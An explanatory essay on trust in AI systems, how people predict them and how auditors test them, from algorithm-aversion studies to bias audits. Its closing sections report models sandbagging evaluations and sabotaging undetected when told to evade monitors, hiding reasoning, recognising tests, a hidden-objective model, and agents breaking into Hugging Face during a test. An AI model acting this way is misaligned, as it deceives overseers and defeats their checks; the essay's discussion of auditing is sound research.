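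The pattern was the same for predicting which songs would be popular (37% and 21%) and how attractive someone would find a potential date (38% and 26%). Participants were told almost nothing about the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 judgment researchers to predict the result for dates, and on average they wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

People preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts followed the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore come from people's confidence in their own judgment.

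A later meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants to find what separates the two reactions. On average, people had a modest preference for AI, of 0.27 standard deviations, when they both considered it more capable than humans and thought the task did not need to be tailored to the individual. If either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of the first case and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples of the second.

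Lu told MIT that people want a doctor or recruiter who sees them as distinct from others. This fits the idea that people want someone who can imagine being in their position, though many may just think that a machine will overlook relevant facts. They may be expecting too much of the doctor, since people who overestimate how well they understand a radiologist probably also overestimate how closely she considers each patient.

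Aversion may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined two decades of consumer experiments with about 76,000 participants and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. Aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while the consumer experiments found the most negative reactions to robots. The kinds of task may differ, but until someone explains the conflict, neither result reliably predicts how people will react to a particular robot.

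Seeing an algorithm do good work can reduce people's aversion to it, just as seeing it make errors can increase that aversion. Knowledge at Wharton describes research from 2023 and 2025 in which 72% of one group said they would not prefer an answer from AI. That fell to 53% in a group with full information about the answers and their sources, and to 46% in a group that didn't know the sources.

### Trusting a chatbot without following it

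People can report a great deal of trust in current language models and still not act on their advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants were told which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed it.

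Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations each. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons more often. It also affirmed what participants proposed in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. With both kinds of adviser, participants who found the adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative. People can form these impressions without knowing how a language model arrives at its advice.

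Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with the chatbot having reduced donations by as much as £10. Maier and colleagues note that even a small shift in advice could matter when so many people use the same chatbots.

The chatbot's advice was also hard to predict from its own choices. When the researchers asked it how it would divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A manager who asked the model what it would do, and expected it to give customers the same advice, would have been wrong by about £60.

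### The double-standard argument

In 2013 Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin after pleading guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge had considered a commercial algorithm's estimate that Loomis was likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the company kept its method secret, but the state's supreme court rejected the appeal in 2016. He couldn't have inspected the workings of the judge's mind either, though hardly anyone demands that of a judge.

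*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and three colleagues, argues that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. Much human decision-making is opaque, even to the person who decides, and the reasons people give may be stories they construct afterwards. Zerilli and his colleagues suspect that people demand more of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are. The later experiments on judges and doctors support that suspicion, but they don't settle whether the demand is wrong. People can make a sensible demand for a bad reason, and demanding more transparency from judges would also remove the double standard.

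Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI can be as transparent as people, but replies that the two are opaque in different ways. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their workings are fairly stable and similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Human lenders will keep discriminating in familiar ways, while an algorithm may discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for.

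This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that people can predict one another. Image experiments in which classifiers and people failed on different pictures give it some support. But Hill compares humanity with all possible AI systems, while a bank uses one system. A loan model that nobody updates is more stable than any loan officer. Hill's test is whether a class of decision-makers is stable, uniform and safe, so it would require much less transparency from an old scoring formula than from a new language model. That seems right, so the standard should depend on how well people know the system's behaviour, not on whether it is human.

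People also trust human decision-makers because they can question them. A rejected applicant can ask a loan officer what would have changed the decision, though the officer's answer may be a rationalisation. The model may be better for answering this question, because the bank can change one entry in the application and run it again, while the officer will remember the first version. The greater advantage of a conversation is that the applicant can mention something that wasn't in the file, such as a hospital stay that made her miss a payment.

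Patients also feel unable to hold AI accountable for mistakes as they could a person, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*. An organisation can take responsibility instead. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, argues that public agencies should explain decisions made with AI to the same standard as other decisions. The agency then remains fully responsible, and citizens can question the agency in ordinary language even if nobody can follow the calculation.

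Responsibility also deters carelessness, since a loan officer who could lose her job has a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking. A model has no job to lose, and training discourages only the errors that its developers thought to measure. But fines can also deter the bank that uses the model, and some human decision-makers face little risk. In the United States, nobody can normally sue a judge for damages over a ruling. Deterrence is therefore a good reason to treat some human decisions differently, but a weak one in Loomis's case.

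The strongest reason to hold machines to a higher standard is that a machine can repeat the same error in every case it handles. Suppose a million people who would repay a loan each apply to three banks. If each bank has its own officers, who wrongly reject 5% of these applicants independently of the other banks, all three banks will reject about 125 people (0.05³ of the million). If the banks all use the same model, which wrongly rejects only 4%, all three will reject the same 40,000 people. The model is more accurate than the officers, but it leaves more than 300 times as many people without a loan.

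Real officers share prejudices, so the number for them would be higher than 125. An error in a widely used model is easier to correct once someone finds it, because one update can fix it everywhere, while retraining thousands of officers takes years. But until the update, an applicant can't avoid the error by going to another bank. This justifies demanding more evidence about a widely used model than about any single officer, though that evidence doesn't have to explain how the model works.

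### What trust in a machine could rest on

People often trust things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had seen its effects in many patients, and bodies are similar enough for that experience to apply to the next patient.

A record of past performance can support trust in a machine in the same way, and we can calculate how much. If a model makes errors at a rate p, the chance that it makes none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 cases without an error, we can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. We would need about 30,000 cases without an error to be as confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

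This reasoning assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones. Theory of mind helps people judge which differences matter to another person's decisions, but they have much less basis for judging this with a model. They therefore need records from each new setting, as in the example of the bank expanding to Brazil. *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem partly because it makes it harder to ensure that a system will work on new cases. It therefore argues for using models that people can interpret, rather than relying on reliability alone.

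The record also has to consist of measured results, because users' impressions can be badly wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation, in which experienced programmers used AI tools on some tasks and not on others. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed they had saved time. Today's tools are much better, but programmers' sense of how much a tool helps may be no more accurate.

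Qi and Wang also use a mathematical model to show why too much trust can do more harm than too little. Workers who underrate an AI system check its work more than necessary, so the benefits of a better system arrive slowly. Workers who overrate it check too little, and over some range, a more capable system can reduce what they and the system achieve together.

A model's good record doesn't help an applicant it wrongly rejects. She needs someone at the bank who can hear about her stay in hospital and has the authority to change the decision. If the bank also has to pay for the model's mistakes, it has a reason to look for them. The manager could then trust the model with British consumer loans without understanding how it reaches its decisions.

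## How can a system be designed so that people can predict it?

A bank choosing between two loan models will normally compare how often each is wrong. It could also measure how well its staff can predict each model's output. Computer scientists use the term simulatability for how well people can work out a system's output for a new input.

### Testing predictability

Researchers use two kinds of test to measure how well people can predict a system, both based on a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the system's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. For example, a participant might learn that a loan model rejected a tenant with one missed payment, then predict whether it would reject the same applicant if she owned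 her home.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both tests to measure whether explanations help people predict a system, and took four precautions. They tested people on cases other than the ones explained, because an explanation often reveals the output. For comparison, they also had people predict without explanations. People had to predict every case, so that explanations covering only a few cases would not look better than they were. Finally, they balanced cases the system got right with cases it got wrong. Otherwise, someone who can tell which applicants will repay could predict a good loan model well while knowing nothing about it.

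The participants were 32 students with some training in computing or statistics. They studied 16 decisions by a neural network and predicted its output for new cases, then saw the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted again. One network classified film reviews by whether they were positive, and another classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, the students predicted the network's output correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes.

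Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. Lists of the features that counted most for or against an output improved predictions about incomes by 11 percentage points. Showing the students a similar known case improved counterfactual predictions by about 10 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so one of them would probably look reliable by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations also seemed unrelated to how much the explanations helped them.

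### A simpler model

The most direct way to make a model predictable is to make it simple enough for people to calculate its predictions themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Every version predicted the same price for each flat, so only the presentation differed.

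Participants who saw the formula with two features predicted the model best. But they did not follow its estimates more closely than other participants did, although those estimates were better than their own.

The first experiment included two flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced much too high. Participants who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices than those who couldn't. Someone who knows the formula can predict that an extra bathroom will raise the model's price without considering whether buyers would pay more for it.

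The researchers think people overlooked what was odd about the flat because the formula gave them too much to look at. When a note pointed out the unusual flats, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where they estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction. A bank could easily do the same by asking loan officers for their own view before showing them the model's prediction.

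The formula with eight features was worst of all, even for predicting the model, though the researchers noticed this only when they went back over their data. Showing people how a model works may therefore help them predict it only if the model is small. Two features predicted prices about as well as eight in this case, but no one has a two-feature formula for more complex tasks such as drafting a contract.

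### Explanations that sound right

Language models are far too complicated for people to work through, but they can generate explanations of their answers in words. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether these explanations allow people to predict a model's other answers. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it then answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation has misled people, even though the second answer is correct.

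In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but when asked, it answered that pork belly was not hard to find in Casablanca.

For each explanation, the researchers collected related questions and kept those whose answers the explanation implied. They defined precision as the share of these questions on which the model gave the implied answer. Precision averaged about 80% for yes/no questions on general knowledge, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who used the explanations to predict the model's answers to these questions would therefore be wrong about one time in five. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision, with a correlation of about 0.02.

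A plausible explanation can raise confidence without raising accuracy because people judge it by whether the facts are right and the argument makes sense. The explanation about pork meets both standards. But to predict the next answer, people need to know whether the model will use the same argument again, and they can't tell that from how good the argument is. They can usually tell with a colleague, because someone who believes that pork is scarce in Casablanca will apply that belief to every kind of pork.

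In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of questions. When volunteers saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but misled volunteers when they included a convincing but irrelevant detail. For example, one participant read a comparison of postal work with more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

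A larger study is more favourable to explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models judge short cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five language models, some of them among the 18, then predicted the answers for slightly different cases, with and without the explanations. The researchers calculated

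normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11 to 37%. But between 5 and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, although the numbers were still equal.

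Most of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain was only about 2 to 4 points smaller. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that others can't access. But the difference is small, which suggests that explanations help mainly by showing a sensible argument for the answer.

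People also might not gain as much as the language models that made these predictions. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger language model and about 30 for a weaker one, but only 2 for people. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

Language models can even score well on such a test without using the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had them predict the output of text classifiers. On several sets of texts, language models that knew only the task and the names of the categories predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time. The classifier itself was wrong in half the cases, so the models must have shared many of its errors. Adding explanations made little difference. When the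 researchers replaced the category names with numbers, the most successful "explanation" was one that revealed the names.

An accurate explanation of one decision may not help people predict the next. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe a 1974 American law that requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons and doesn't accept a low score as one. They worry that such duties can become a formality. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that her missed payment counted most, but its manager might still be unable to predict how the model will treat the next applicant who missed one.

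### Expected errors and stated doubts

Developers can also try to make a system fail where people expect it to. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people work with a simulated AI adviser whose errors followed rules the researchers had chosen. People used the adviser better when the rule was short, and when the adviser failed in every case the rule covered, not just some. A bank choosing between two equally accurate loan models should therefore prefer the one whose errors are easier to describe. Developers have less control over where a language model fails.

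If a system flags its uncertain answers, users don't need to work out for themselves where it fails. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and answered the questions more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

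These warnings are useful only if they appear where the errors are. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 answers and marks 20 answers as doubtful. If 8 of the errors are among those 20, a user who checks them is left with 2 errors in the other 80, an error rate of 2.5%. If the model marks answers at random, she can expect to find only 2 errors, and the error rate in the other 80 is still about 10%. Mayne and colleagues describe the evidence on language models' calibration as inconsistent, so a developer would have to test the warnings for each model and task.

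Removing human cues may also help, since Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that people project less onto a plainly presented system. But Kim's result suggests a drawback, because people paid most heed to the warning that sounded most like a person. Developers who train a chatbot to have a consistent character also want users to predict its manner as they would a person's. A compromise would be to keep the manner but drop cosmetic features, such as simulated typing, that suggest a human is working on the answer.

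### Teaching people where a system fails

Instead of changing the system, developers can teach people about it. They collect questions the system gets wrong, look for types of question on which it often fails, and tell users not to rely on it for those. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide which types are worth teaching:

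coverage = errors of this type / all errors

error ratio = errors of this type / correct answers of this type

If a model makes 100 errors on a long test, and 24 of them are among 60 questions about percentages, the coverage is 24% and the error ratio is 24/36, or about 0.67. Someone who stops using the model for percentages avoids those 24 errors, but has to find another way to answer the 36 questions that the model would have got right.

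In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people such failure patterns for GPT-3.5, and found that people working with the model did not answer more accurately afterwards. Stringham and colleagues thought answer accuracy was partly the wrong measure, because a user may learn not to trust the model on statistics and still not know the answer herself. So they asked 20 participants only whether they would use the model for each question, before and after the same lessons. Eighteen made more accurate judgments after the lessons, but accuracy fell in four subject areas.

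| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied lessons to the wrong questions. A lesson about one type of question helps only if people can recognise that type, and here they again had to rely on their own sense of which questions are alike.

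The figures for single subjects are very uncertain because most subjects had only one or two questions. Everyone answered the same questions twice, and no group did so without the lessons, so practice may explain part of the overall gain. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Those without graduate training in computer science gained more (20 points, compared with 11), which suggests that ordinary users might benefit too.

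Better models may have fewer error patterns that users can be taught to expect. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time on five kinds of problem, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o was that unreliable on only one kind, which accounted for 11% of its errors. A user could easily remember that one kind, but would have no warning of the other 89% of errors.

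### When an update breaks what people have learned

Lessons and experience help people predict a system only as long as it stays the same. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A user who had tested it carefully in March would have been relying on answers little better than guessing by June.

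An update can cause trouble even if it makes a system more accurate. In a second paper from 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed a way to measure this:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, but the new one is right on only 70 of the original 80. Compatibility is then 70/80, or 87.5%. The new version fails on ten cases where users had learned to trust the old one, and succeeds on 15 of the 20 that the old one got wrong. If the two versions' errors were completely unrelated, we would expect a compatibility of 85%. A compatibility of 87.5% is only slightly higher, so what people knew about the old version's errors is almost useless for predicting the new one's.

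The update does most harm to users who knew the old version best. Someone who knew exactly where it failed could have done those 20 cases herself and got 18 right, for a combined total of 98. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she will accept the system's answers on the other 80 cases, but only 70 of those answers are now right, so the total will fall to 88. For someone who had always accepted every answer, the total would rise from 80 to 85.

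Bansal and colleagues found in experiments that more accurate updates could make people and the system do worse together. They also found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three data sets about high-stakes decisions. They suggested penalising new errors more heavily during training. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, but may be worthwhile. With an update that gets 83 cases right, including all of the original 80, the expert user would still reach 98 straight away. With the version that gets 85 right, she would have to learn its errors from scratch, and if she then got nine tenths of the remaining 15 right, she would reach only 98.5.

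### Predictability against capability

A less accurate system can be the better choice if people can predict its errors and prevent enough of them. Suppose one loan model makes 50 errors in 1,000 applications, all among the 200 self-employed applicants, and another makes 30 errors scattered across all kinds of applicants. If the bank uses the first model but has loan officers decide the 200 self-employed applications, and they are wrong on 10% of them, it makes 20 errors, 10 fewer than with the second model, though it has to pay for 200 human decisions. If the officers are wrong on 20%, the bank makes 40 errors and should choose the second model.

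Predictability loses much of its value where nobody can do better than the system. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing people a model's confidence helped them know when to trust it, but did not make their decisions more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge that the model lacks. Predictability also matters more when users can't check the result. A programmer who can test code thoroughly may reasonably prefer the more capable model, even if its mistakes are strange, because she will catch most of them. A parent asking about a medicine can't test the answer safely, so she has more reason to prefer a system that fails where she expects it to.

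Requiring a system's answers to be predictable would also rule out the most useful systems. Nobody needs a chess program whose moves they can foresee, or a loan model that only repeats what the manager would have said. Users mostly need to predict whether an answer will be right. They can do this without being able to produce the answer themselves, as Stringham and colleagues' participants did when they judged whether to use the model.

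## How can a system be audited when intuition about it is unreliable?

A bank manager interviews a new accountant, calls her last employer and checks her work for a few weeks before letting her work unsupervised. Interviews predict performance less well than most managers believe. A 2022 review of hiring research by Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that later job performance has a correlation of about 0.19 with unstructured interviews and about 0.42 with interviews that use a fixed set of questions. Banks can still rely on a few checks because managers already know a lot about accountants, but managers would learn much less about a loan model from as few checks.

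### What a clean record proves

Suppose the manager checks 20 of the accountant's invoices and finds no mistakes. If the checks are independent, they alone rule out only error rates above 13.9% at 95% confidence, because an accountant with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right (0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

But the manager also uses what he knows from past hires. Suppose nine in ten accountants with her qualifications get 1% of invoices wrong, and one in ten gets 15% wrong. A careful accountant passes all 20 checks 82% of the time, and a careless one 4% of the time. If she passes all 20, the chance that she is careless falls from 10% to about 0.5%.

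The manager has no such figures for a new kind of loan model, so he is left with 13.9%. A reference is also less useful, because another bank that was happy with the model may have used an earlier version or run it with different software. A trial period works for the accountant partly because she will be the same person when it ends, but the model's developer may update it the following week.

Checks on a model cost little, so the bank can run the 300 needed to bring the bound on its failure rate down to about 1%. But a model with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing all 300, and a model handles far more cases than a person does. At that rate, an accountant who handles 5,000 invoices a year makes 25 mistakes, while a model used a million times makes 5,000.

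The bound also holds only for cases like those the bank sampled. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, the 300 checks include about six of them, and six correct decisions are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% in that group. While the group is small, even that rate would mean failures on only 0.8% of all applications (2% of 39%). If the bank then advertises to the self-employed and they become 30% of applicants, the same model could fail on almost 12% of all applications.

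Auditors may not know which differences between cases matter. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested classifiers that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the classifiers did worse on images from other hospitals. Such networks could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly. Identifying the hospital helps predict the diagnosis if pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, but a radiologist would hardly think to check whether a classifier does this.

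### Asking again with one detail changed

An auditor with access to an algorithm can change one fact about a person and run the algorithm again to see whether the decision changes. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody can usefully ask a judge or a recruiter how they would have decided if one fact had been different, because they may lie or may not know. The paper argues that an auditor can therefore prove discrimination by an algorithm without understanding its code, by examining the data it learned from and testing how its answers change with different inputs.

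The nearest equivalent for auditing people is to send employers fictitious job applications. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Those with white-sounding names brought about 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. The gap was good evidence of discrimination in general, but about four CVs per advertisement were too few to show which employers discriminated. Sending each one a thousand nearly identical CVs wouldn't have worked, because recruiters would have noticed.

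An auditor can easily test a loan model for sex bias by running 1,000 past applications through it twice, once marked "male" and once marked "female", with everything else unchanged. Suppose the decision changes in 60 cases. In 50 of them the model approves only the "male" version, and in the other 10 it approves only the "female" version. The model therefore approves 40 fewer of the 1,000 applications when they are marked "female". If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries.

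Most banks would leave sex out of the model, so this test would find nothing. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn that an algorithm without access to a characteristic may use something correlated with it. Suppose the model accepts 70% of men and 60% of women. The auditor changes other entries one at a time and finds that marking all part-time workers as full-time raises acceptance to 71% for men and 67% for women. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 4, so that entry accounts for most of it.

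The bank may reply that part-time workers do repay less often. The auditor can check this by retraining the model without the entry for part-time work. If the new model predicts repayment almost as well, the bank will find the entry hard to defend. If it predicts much worse, the bank has an argument for keeping the entry, and a court knows how much accuracy would be lost by narrowing the gap. The test is still incomplete, because nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

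Retraining is possible only if the bank has kept its data and records. Kleinberg and his co-authors want the law to require this, and they think that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect. They trace an algorithm's discrimination to human choices about what it predicts, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from. For example, a model trained to predict whom loan officers approved will copy the officers' prejudices, while one trained to predict who repaid may not.

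Changing one detail at a time also has limits. With 30 yes-or-no entries there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs of changes and more than a billion combinations, so the auditor still has to guess which ones matter. Some changes produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job, so the model's decisions about them mean little. A letter to a chatbot has no fixed list of entries to change. Chatbots may also answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to ask each version repeatedly.

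### Choosing tests by type of failure

Auditors who test a model mainly on problems they find hard may miss its failures on easier ones. ChatGPT 3.5 failed about one in five school mathematics problems, whether people found them easy or hard, so auditors who tried only hard problems would have missed its failures on the easy ones.

Auditors can list the ways such systems are known to fail and write many test cases for each. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published a method for doing this, called CheckList, in 2020. Someone testing a program that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative might add a "not", swap one name for another or introduce a spelling mistake. They then check whether the answer changes exactly when it should. In the researchers' experiment, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many faults.

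The list comes from failures somebody has already seen. Developers partly compensate by using other programs to search for new failures. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI repeated attacks that had worked in earlier testing and ran new automated ones, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Automated searches are not limited to what a human tester thinks of, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure.

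### Letting models predict models

If people predict models badly, another model might do better. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, using 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked a language model to predict each score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from a description of the test that left out its name and any results. GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points for those from 2025. Guessing the average score every time would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points.

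Seven doctoral students in language technology and machine learning also made 20 predictions each. These specialists had a full description of the test, but their predictions were off by 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points for guessing the average. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion.

GPT-5's forecasts are too rough to replace a test. If it predicts a score of 80, the true score could easily be 65 or 95, and a bank would treat a model that scored 65 very differently from one that scored 95. The forecasts are more useful for deciding what to test first. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder than at predicting exact scores, and its error fell to 9.3 points on 23 new results where its stated confidence was above 50%.

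Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy. In 32 of them, the predictor had underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only 35% of the time. In another 22, it had wrongly predicted that a model good at one kind of task would be equally good at another. People make that mistake too, so a predictor trained on human writing may reproduce some human intuitions about machines.

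The reliability of such a predictor also depends on the task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent language models how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a smaller machine-learning system. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the actual results (R² = 0.49). Its R² was 0.94 for a system that detects abusive comments but 0.39 for one that recognises dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. An auditor would therefore have to check the predictor on each kind of task before relying on it.

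### Looking inside the network

Interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings, can reveal faults that no test question triggers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

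The teams knew there was something to find, which real auditors don't. They also had several methods, including searching the training data, so the result doesn't show that interpretability was essential. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, wrote that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. An auditor who finds nothing in the other three quarters can't conclude that nothing is there.

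Pictures of a network's workings can also be convincing without being informative. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier supposedly relies on. When they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, some of the methods still highlighted much the same parts. An auditor could therefore see the outline of a tumour highlighted even if the network had learned nothing about tumours. Auditors can test such an explanation by changing the highlighted part of the image and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

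### Reading the model's reasoning

Auditors can also read a language model's written reasoning. The reasoning may leave out what led to the answer, but it can still reveal misbehaviour that the answer alone would not show. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says this monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. It also mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called the method valuable but "fragile".

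Auditing a model by reading its written reasoning became less effective with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. It stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, but also says that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

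In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence that Astra is better behaved. That may be right, but if the monitor depends on the models' written reasoning, it may also be missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 80% of one model's misdeeds and 40% of another's will flag the second half as often even if both misbehave equally often. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor needs known cases of misbehaviour by each model so that she can measure how many the monitor catches.

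Later models could be even harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped design, in which a network passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more processing before producing any text. The safety experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps are completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard to keep reasoning readable.

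### When the system recognises a test

All these methods except monitoring in real use assume that a system behaves the same in a test as it does afterwards. Even an unintelligent system can break that assumption. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Language models can often recognise tests without being programmed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. If one of each is picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the test the higher probability about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Recognising a test may also affect how a model behaves in it. Anthropic reported the same year that when its researchers weakened the internal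 patterns linked to such recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

If a model behaves differently in tests than with customers, 300 clean checks put an upper limit on its failure rate only in tests. The accountant may also be more careful in her first weeks, but the manager expects that, and few people can keep up an act for months. An auditor can reduce the problem by drawing test cases from real work, as OpenAI did with its programming tasks, and by continuing to check after release.

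### Naming a motive

Auditors often explain a failure by saying what the system was trying to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

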